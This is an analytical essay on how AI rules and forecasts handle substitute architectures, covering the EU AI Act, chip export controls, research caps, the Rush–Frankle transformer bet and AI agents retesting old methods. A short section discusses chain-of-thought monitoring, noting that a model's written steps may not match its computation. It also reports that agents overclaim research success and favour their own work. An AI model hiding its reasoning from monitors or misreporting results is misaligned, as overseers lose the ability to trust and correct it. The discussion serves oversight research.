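Switching a model from attention to recurrence would not have taken it outside this definition, because both count as deep learning. The list was so broad that the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the law's progress, describes the Commission's definition as technology-neutral. The member states objected that methods like statistics and search also appear in much ordinary software.

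A new compromise text in July 2022 refocused the definition of AI on machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers*. In November, the Council of the European Union said in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) that it made this change because the law needed clear criteria for telling AI from "more classical software systems". The Council deleted the annex and the Commission's power to update it. It allowed later acts to specify techniques within the two remaining families, to keep the law "flexible and future proof".

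The final Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system by what it does, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a copy of the amended text, marks changes to a few other definitions but not to this one. The European Commission's *Recital 12* gives the official reasons for the definition: legal certainty, agreement with international organisations and room for rapid technical change. The ability to infer is meant to distinguish AI from programs that only follow rules written by people. The recital still names machine learning and logic-based approaches, but only as examples.

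So the EU's change only partly illustrates how substitute techniques can escape a rule. The breadth of the category mattered more than whether the law used a list. A new kind of neural network could have escaped the American rule, which named one architecture, but not the EU's draft, which named nearly the whole field.

A functional definition also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what counts as inferring. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) offers guidance on this question and splits the definition into seven elements, which needn't all be present during both development and use. An export officer deciding whether one product needs a licence would find such a test hard to apply. If the 2020 rule had covered all software that learns to find objects in satellite images, it would have caught tools for farming and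 mapping. Its narrow wording protected those businesses but didn't cover substitutes.

### Chip controls and Chinese model designs

Controls on an input, such as chips, don't have to name an architecture. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the October 2022 restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The stated aim was to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, many commentators argued that the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to adopt more efficient designs. The usual examples are sparse experts, where each token uses only a few sub-networks, and linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size.

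Developers' own statements support a narrower claim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company sent each token to experts on at most four machines, partly because it was using the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The controls clearly affected how DeepSeek arranged its experts, but not whether it used them.

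Moonshot's reasons for its designs, a lower loss at the same compute and cheaper processing of long texts, would apply to a company anywhere.

The dates are also evidence against the strong version of the claim. Google researchers published top-k routing in 2017 and the Switch Transformer in 2021, before the first of these chip rules. Linear attention (2020) and its delta-rule version (2021) came largely from Swiss institutes.

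American developers, who can buy the best chips, have adopted the same designs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design with Llama 4 the same year, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine experts with recurrent layers. MiniMax, a Chinese company subject to the same controls, went from linear attention back to full attention.

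One part of the 2022 export rule put sparse expert models at a disadvantage, because they depend on fast links between chips more than dense models do. The rule restricted chips based partly on the speed of these links, so Nvidia cut that speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second in the H800.

None of this rules out an effect, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done without the controls. Chinese developers seem to have adopted delta-rule layers in large models sooner than American developers did, but this comparison covers only open models, since the leading American laboratories rarely publish their architectures. The controls most likely gave Chinese developers another reason to do what the field was already doing, and had their clearest effect on engineering details.

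These designs weaken controls meant to keep a country below a fixed level of capability more than controls meant to keep it behind its rivals. A developer with a quarter of its rival's compute is about a year behind if its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and two years behind if it doubles each year. The rival also uses sparse experts, so the relative gap stays roughly the same, although their measured gain of about 7 over dense models would more than make up for the shortage if the rival stayed with dense models. If the aim is to keep a country below a fixed level of capability, the same gain cuts the compute it needs to about a seventh, which makes the control much less effective. The 1.5-fold gain from recurrent layers would matter far less.

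### Limits on research and on unreadable reasoning

Some proposals would restrict the search for better methods. In November 2025 Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Without the research restrictions, the cap would become less effective as methods improved. If researchers found a method seven times as efficient, a run at the limit would achieve what used to take 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Barnett's count of past innovations suggests that compute limits alone wouldn't stop researchers from finding such methods.

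A ban like this covers improvements of every kind, so developers could not avoid it by changing architecture. They could still use published methods in place of new research. The xLSTM, Mamba-3 and Kimi Delta Attention are all public, as are several ways of converting a trained transformer. Developers could adapt these methods for years, and the agreement would need a rule on whether that counts as research. Such a rule would be hard to write. Srećković and colleagues, for example, got SGD, an old algorithm, to match Adam in a small model merely by choosing better settings.

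Such rules would also be hard to enforce. Some of the innovations Barnett counted needed almost no compute, so inspectors who only watched data centres would miss such work. They would have to monitor researchers instead, which would seriously intrude on privacy and hold back much useful work, since the methods that speed up a dangerous model also speed up a medical one.

Another concern is that models may reason in ways people can't read. Many language models write out intermediate steps when solving hard problems, which lets an overseer look for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Tomek Korbak and about 40 other researchers asked developers to consider this advantage when choosing an architecture. Others want developers to hold back designs that reason without text.

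If hidden reasoning were banned, developers could still use ordinary models that write their steps down. An early experiment gives some idea of how much performance they would lose. In December 2024, researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego trained a model called Coconut to feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing a word at each step. It solved 34% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43% for the same model with written steps. On a puzzle that requires searching through logical connections, it scored 97%, compared with 78% with written steps. A ban would therefore have substantially lowered performance on the puzzle but not on the mathematics problems. However, the model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so these results are a poor guide to how much performance a leading developer would lose.

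A rule that names an architecture would work badly in this case. A rule against recurrent networks would apply to Kimi K3, even though that model writes out its reasoning. The same rule could miss a transformer that runs the same layers many times before it produces a word, because that transformer has full attention and no recurrent memory of the text.

The key property is how long a chain of reasoning a model can complete without writing anything. A standard transformer is limited to about as many steps as it has layers, and a longer chain has to pass through the text. Mamba and the delta-rule layers mostly keep a similar limit, but the old LSTM doesn't have it, and ParaRNN's layers partly avoid it. Two substitutes for full attention could therefore have about the same loss but differ in the property the rule is meant to protect.

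Regulators could cover all these designs by testing the result, for example by requiring a developer to show that a monitor reading the model's text catches planted misbehaviour at a certain rate. Even an ordinary transformer might fail this test, because the steps a model writes don't always match what it computes.

### What a costly substitute buys

The substitute for the technique named in the satellite-image rule was unusually good, so that case doesn't show that rules on named techniques are pointless. If a substitute needs more compute, the rule still causes some delay, which the delay formula can estimate. If every developer had to return from sparse experts to dense models, the sevenfold gap in compute would delay them by 1.4 to 2.8 years, depending on how fast compute grows. Giving up full attention would probably add less than six months of delay from the compute gap, plus the time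 for engineering.

Gaining a year or more can be valuable if someone uses the time, for instance to build better tests or negotiate a broader agreement. But gaining that time requires nearly everyone to comply, and the 2020 rule bound only exporters subject to American law.

Restricting a technique works only if developers need much longer to replace it than lawmakers need to respond. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise its control lists once a year, and the AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. If developers can replace a technique in six months, a regulator who bans techniques one at a time will always be behind. Annual revisions could keep up if each replacement took several years.

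Rules on inputs such as computing power go out of date too. In December 2022 the Wassenaar states raised a performance threshold for controlled computer technology from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops, a measure of computing speed, because ordinary processors were about to make the old limit meaningless. But governments can update such a rule for every neural network architecture by changing one number.

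The AI Act uses both a compute threshold and a definition based on capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If sparse experts kept their sevenfold gain at that scale, a model using them could match a dense model trained at the threshold with about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to it. The Commission can still designate it as having high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, whatever their design. As the most advanced models improve, a model that meets this definition one year may not meet it the next, even though it is no less dangerous.

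## Modelling revivals in a forecast

A developer who loses a technique may have several substitutes to choose from, and the delay depends on whichever is ready first. The formula ln f / ln g covers one substitute that needs no further work. With several substitutes, the delay in years is

D = min over i of (Tᵢ + ln fᵢ / ln g)

Here i indexes the substitutes, Tᵢ is the time needed to make substitute i ready, fᵢ is its compute gap, and g is the factor by which available compute grows each year. "Min" means the smallest of the totals.

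### Delay with two substitutes

If developers could no longer use the transformer at 2023 levels of compute, they could return immediately to the LSTM, which would need about 352 times as much compute, or spend two years developing a method that would then need no extra compute. The 352 and the growth factor of 4.1 come from Gundlach and colleagues, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| Substitute | T | f | Delay if g = 4.1 | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 1.1 |
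|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old LSTM | 0 | 352 | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 62 years |
| New method | 2 years | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

D is two years in each case. The new method helps much more when compute grows slowly, because the wait without it is then very long.

The formula assumes that developers work on all the substitutes at once. This assumption matters less when one of them is ready from the start, because compute keeps growing while developers work on the others. If they spend two years on the new method and it fails, the LSTM still catches up after 4.2 years rather than 6.2. Adding T to the wait for compute is somewhat pessimistic for a substitute that needs both engineering and more compute, since engineers can work while compute grows.

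T is the hardest input to estimate. Large-scale use of DeltaNet-type layers began little more than a year after the parallel algorithm appeared, but state-space models took about five years to get from HiPPO to the first Nemotron hybrids. Two years is a reasonable guess for a method whose missing part someone has already found. If nobody has found it, T could be almost anything, so it's better to estimate the probability that the method will work at all.

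If the new method has a 50% chance of working, the average delay is 3.1 years. But the actual delay would be either 2 years or 4.2, so a forecaster should carry both outcomes forward with their probabilities.

### Substitutes that fail together

Suppose there are five undeveloped substitutes, and each has a 20% chance of working. (This is close to the top of the 8–19% range for the share of well-known transformer changes that became standard, though being adopted isn't quite the same as working.) If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one works.

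Independence is a strong assumption. If there is also a 30% chance that a shared cause defeats all five, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.7 × 67%, or 47%. Extra substitutes then help much less:

| Number of substitutes | Chance that at least one works, if independent | With a 30% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |

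No number of substitutes can raise the last column above 70%.

In the table, 0.2 is the chance that a substitute works if the shared failure doesn't happen, so the substitute's overall chance is only 14%. But a 0.2 taken from a historical rate probably already includes some shared failures. To keep the overall chance at 0.2, each substitute must work with probability 0.2/0.7, or 29%, when there is no shared failure. The chance of at least one success then rises from 47% to 57%.

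The substitutes could all fail together because they need the same input, such as growing compute, or because they share a weakness. For example, the xLSTM, Mamba-3 and Kimi Delta Attention are all substitutes for full attention that keep a state of fixed size, so they will probably all fail at a task that needs exact recall from a million-token text. For that task, they count as roughly one substitute. Sparse attention counts as another because it keeps every earlier token available.

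The delay also depends on the kind of shared failure. In the next table, each new method takes two years and then has no compute gap, and the LSTM is the fallback.

| Delay | Independent failures | Shared failure of the new methods only | Shared failure that also stops compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| 4.2 years | 33% | 53% | 23% |
| No date | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The median delay is 2 years in the first case and 4.2 years in the others. An average would be meaningless in the last column because 30% of the outcomes have no date.

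### Avoiding double counting

Most AI forecasts start from a trend that already includes the effect of past substitutions. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Developers achieved that growth with whatever methods worked at the time, including sparse experts and probably hybrids. A forecaster who adds another factor of 1.5 a year for revived methods counts them twice, and the forecast will be too high by a factor of 2.25 after two years.

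A stock of substitutes should change the forecast's worst cases. Suppose the trend puts some capability three years away, and there is a 10% chance that developers lose an important technique before then. If the only substitute is like the old LSTM, the capability arrives after 7.2 years in those cases. If developers have a substitute with a gap of 1.5 that takes half a year to prepare, the delay is 0.8 years and the capability arrives after 3.8 years. In the other 90% of cases, it arrives after three years with either substitute.

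The average forecast falls slightly, from 3.4 years to 3.1, because a mild setback has replaced a severe one. A forecaster who never allowed for setbacks has no reason to make this reduction.

The same care applies to setbacks. Companies have run into dead ends, such as MiniMax's first hybrids, throughout the period the trend covers, so the trend already includes their effect. A forecast needs an extra deduction only for a setback that is worse or more widespread than those in the past.

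Forecasters can also double count compute. Many forecasting models multiply growth in compute by a separate, steady improvement in algorithms. According to Gundlach and colleagues, much of that improvement may come from growth in compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. If so, algorithmic progress should also slow in a scenario where compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues name *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, among the forecasts that assume smooth algorithmic gains at any level of compute.

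### Whether progress comes in large jumps

In the model, a substitute restores an existing trend. Some people instead expect a new method to push progress above the trend. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let one small project's AI improve itself and quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across many groups, as in most other technologies, so that no project could get very far ahead.

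In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made a newer case for a jump. He argues that the human brain runs on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that language models are a different kind of thing. On this view, someone will eventually find that algorithm, and AI based on it will need far less compute than today's models. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results with this kind of AI to superintelligence could take only 0–30 person-years of research.

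In the delay formula, such a method would have an f far below 1. With f = 0.01 and T = 2, the total delay is 2 − 3.3 = −1.3 years, so the capability would arrive 1.3 years earlier than on the old trend. Developers would want such a method even if they had lost nothing, so it belongs in a separate upside scenario with its own probability. The trend already includes jumps of the size and frequency seen in the past decade, so the scenario should cover only larger ones.

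Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for the view that progress comes in jumps. They conclude that progress in algorithms has been more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. But that conclusion rests mostly on the transformer's large gain, which depends on comparing the transformer with the LSTM of 2017.

Even the transformer's effect was partly gradual. By one extrapolation, its advantage over the LSTM grew by about 29% a year between 2017 and 2023, even though it was a single invention. Sasha Rush, who wrote a widely used guide to the transformer, recalled in 2022 that it was obviously useful for translation immediately, but that nobody in Rush's position could have foreseen how important it would become. So a single insight can matter enormously, as Yudkowsky expected, and still take years to have its full effect, which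 gives competitors time to copy it.

Revivals are weak evidence in this debate because a set-aside method counts as revived once it matches the leading method, so a list of revivals will be full of near ties. The gain of about 1.5 for delta-rule hybrids doesn't rule out a method with a gain of 1,000. One revival also did produce a jump. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a deep convolutional network had an error rate of about 15%, while the best entry of any other kind had 26%.

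The history more directly supports one part of Byrnes's argument, that a very good method could exist without anyone using it. Backpropagation was available for at least ten years before researchers made good use of it, and parallel training of gated recurrences for about six. These delays also suggest that the people who first have such a method may not notice what it can do, which is hard to reconcile with a very fast takeoff by its inventors.

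*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives a different reason to expect a successor to the transformer. Researchers have proved that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a central conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a good argument that something will replace full attention for long texts. It is little help in estimating the size of the improvement, and hybrid models have already achieved part of it.

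### The Rush–Frankle wager

Rush and Jonathan Frankle, another machine-learning researcher, have a public bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead. Under the terms listed in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, the answer is "Yes" if a "Transformer-like" model still leads in "most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on 1 January 2027, and "No" otherwise.

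Frankle took "Yes" and Rush took "No". Rush explained the choice in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. S4, an early state-space model, was doing well on some tasks, and Rush wanted to back the idea that someone in a lab with a small budget could invent something radically new. Rush had also reviewed the transformer's first five years and concluded that nothing important about its core had changed.

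Even so, Rush expected to lose the bet. Developers have to collect chips and build software years before they train a very large model, which makes them conservative. Chipmakers then design for the transformer, which makes other methods harder to explore. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

Forecasters on Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus have estimated the probability of the proposition. The users will_aldred and elifland wrote the Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024).

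| Date | Site | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | Metaculus (13 forecasters) | 72% |
| 17 August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| 21 September 2025 | Metaculus (16 forecasters) | 90% |
| 22 November 2025 | Metaculus (19 forecasters) | 98% |
| 19 April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

On 5 December 2026 the bet was still open, with less than four weeks to run. Neither Rush nor Frankle seems to have said publicly how they will treat hybrid models.

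The main uncertainty is now whether linear attention counts as attention. Only 26% of the token-mixing layers in Kimi K3 use softmax attention, and the rest are recurrent layers that are also a form of linear attention. Depending on the answer, K3 is either entirely a transformer or mostly a recurrent network. Mamba-2 raises the same problem.

A trader on Manifold asked early on whether hybrids would count and was told they would, as long as the added parts weren't breakthroughs in their own right. Another trader reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, and Rush replied, roughly, that the model is a transformer as long as the experts are. Strictly, the experts in most such models are only feed-forward networks, so Rush's reading was generous, which helps Frankle.

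The strongest models are also closed. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs the same block of layers several times for each token. This would make it recurrent in depth, but it would still use attention. If OpenAI doesn't publish the design, the bettors will have to guess what it is.

A rough calculation shows how much a forecast depends on how the question is worded. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the leading model mixes tokens mostly by softmax attention, a 38% chance that it is a hybrid that uses less softmax attention, and a 2% chance that it uses none.

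| Chance that a hybrid counts as "Transformer-like" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 0% | 60% |

This is about the size of the gap between the two sites, so different readings of the question could explain the gap, though so could thin trading on Manifold. Given Rush's answer about experts, hybrids will probably count, and a forecast of about 95% seems reasonable. If Rush loses, it will be partly because of the word "like", since state-space layers did end up in large language models.

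### Writing better questions

Another Manifold question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, avoids some of these problems with a clearer test. It resolves "No" only if the leading design differs from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks, and it resolves "Yes" if the result is too close to call. It stood at 97% on 14 December 2025, when it had only about two weeks left to run.

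Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, a share that can be measured. But linear attention counts as attention, so a model without any softmax could qualify. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts a model must have, covers only public models and leaves the choice of model to one named judge.

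These examples and the wager suggest some rules:

1. Define the architecture by something one can count, such as the share of token-mixing layers that use softmax attention.
2. Say in advance how to classify hybrids, linear attention, mixture of experts, looped models and diffusion.
3. Name one ranking and one date. "Most benchmarked tasks" has no agreed list.
4. Ask about models whose designs are public, and say what happens if the design stays secret.
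5. Include a rule for ties.

A forecaster could ask whether, on 1 January 2028, the open-weight model with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index will use softmax attention in at least half of its token-mixing layers. Sparse and sliding-window attention would count, but linear attention and state-space layers wouldn't. If two models tied, the older one would be used, and if the developer hadn't published the layer types by 1 March, the question would be void. The answer for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be no, because only about a quarter of its layers qualify.

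Even a well-written question about labels is a poor measure of robustness, because a leading model could be 100% attention while a recurrent model needs only 1.1 times the compute to match it. A better question for measuring robustness is whether anyone will publish, by a given date, a comparison at 10²⁴ operations in which a model without softmax attention needs at most 1.5 times the compute of the best model with it.

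### AI agents and old ideas

Several revivals needed only a careful test that nobody had run. AI agents, which can write code and run experiments by themselves, might make such tests easy. That would reduce T for many substitutes at once and raise the chance that someone finds the good ones.

Testing these ideas at small scale looks feasible. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does 10²⁰ operations in about three days. Testing the 17 transformer changes from the 2021 list that haven't become standard, with 20 settings each, would take 340 runs of that size, or about one day on 1,000 chips. The main expense used to be paying researchers to write and debug 17 implementations.

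Agents can already do much of this work. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that edits a training program, runs it and learns from the resulting loss. The agent beat human experts on a small benchmark that trains a language model on one chip, and stopping bad runs early made it up to 2.4 times as efficient with its experiments. The paper concludes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, now limits the rate of discovery. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on a single chip can't show gains that appear only at scale.

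*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gave agents nine tasks in making language models more efficient without loss of quality. The agents found a wide range of changes to architecture and software, and a program that combined selected ideas improved model quality. The benchmark isn't designed to measure whether the ideas are new, but novelty hardly matters when agents are retesting old ideas.

A third experiment comes close to a forced switch. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one agent had to design a vision transformer without attention between different places in the image. It proposed, coded, ran and interpreted dozens of rounds of experiments over hundreds of chip-hours, with each human intervention recorded. Someone who could no longer use a technique would want to give an agent much the same task.

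Newer models also make human researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it is easier to check whether a script runs faster than whether an architecture is good.

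*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In that case, any T based on past revivals is much too long. But a trend fitted on 2026 data already includes some of the acceleration, so adding all of it to that trend would count part of it twice.

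The evidence on the other side concerns judgement and originality. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could come up with a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars of chip time.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models that did tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

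Reusing existing ideas is a serious weakness when inventing new methods, but much less of one when retesting old ones. The models' training data includes descriptions of the LSTM and the delta rule, whereas Owen and Bye deliberately chose something it didn't include. For retesting, relying on first attempts is a bigger problem. SGD looked hopeless for language models until researchers searched for the right batch size and momentum, and an agent that stopped at the first failed run would also have concluded that it didn't work.

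Poor judgement also produces false revivals. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI will claim it can automate research when it can't. Suppose 10 of 100 old ideas work, and an agent recognises eight of them but also approves 20% of the other 90. It then reports 26 successes, of which 18 are wrong. People, or better agents, would have to repeat the tests, preferably at a larger scale.

Large tests still need a lot of compute, with or without agents. One run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy the same 1,000 chips for about a month, roughly 30 times as long as all 340 small runs combined. So agents probably already reduce T for substitutes that need code and tuning. They help much less with methods whose strengths or weaknesses appear only in large models, as with the reasoning deficit that MiniMax noticed.

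### Signs that should move a forecast

Some events would change a particular input of the model, which makes it easier to decide in advance how far to move.

| Sign | Input it changes | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An outside group compares a recurrent or hybrid model with the best 2026 transformer at 10²⁴ operations or more | f | Replaces an extrapolation with a measurement, in either direction |
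| Serving software supports a new recurrent layer on the day of its release | T | Shorter delay |
| Compute for the largest training runs grows twofold a year instead of fourfold | g | Roughly doubles the delay for any large gap |
| A recurrent model without attention recalls facts from long texts as well as a transformer | Chance of shared failure | More of the recurrent layers count as real substitutes |
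| Agents match an unseen human technique in a test like Owen and Bye's | T and the chance of success | Shorter delay, and more weight on methods nobody has tried |

Recall is worth watching closely because hybrids currently hide weaknesses in it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found that its Olmo Hybrid model beats a transformer most clearly on words that carry meaning, but that the advantage almost disappears on words that repeat an earlier passage exactly. If later hybrids keep that pattern with fewer and fewer attention layers, they are becoming less dependent on attention. Raschka's gallery of model designs lists each model's type of attention, so anyone can track its use across releases. A move from one attention layer in four to one in 16, without a loss in recall, would be strong evidence of this shift. Another large model built like K3 would add little evidence, because developers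 copy each other.

A developer's return to full attention is harder to interpret. If the developer blames slow or unreliable software, T should go up for the next year or two and f can stay the same. If it reports that its hybrid got worse at reasoning as it grew, and publishes the measurements, f should go up for every hybrid of that type. The chance of a shared failure should also go up, unless another developer has already tested a similar hybrid at the same size and found no decline in reasoning.
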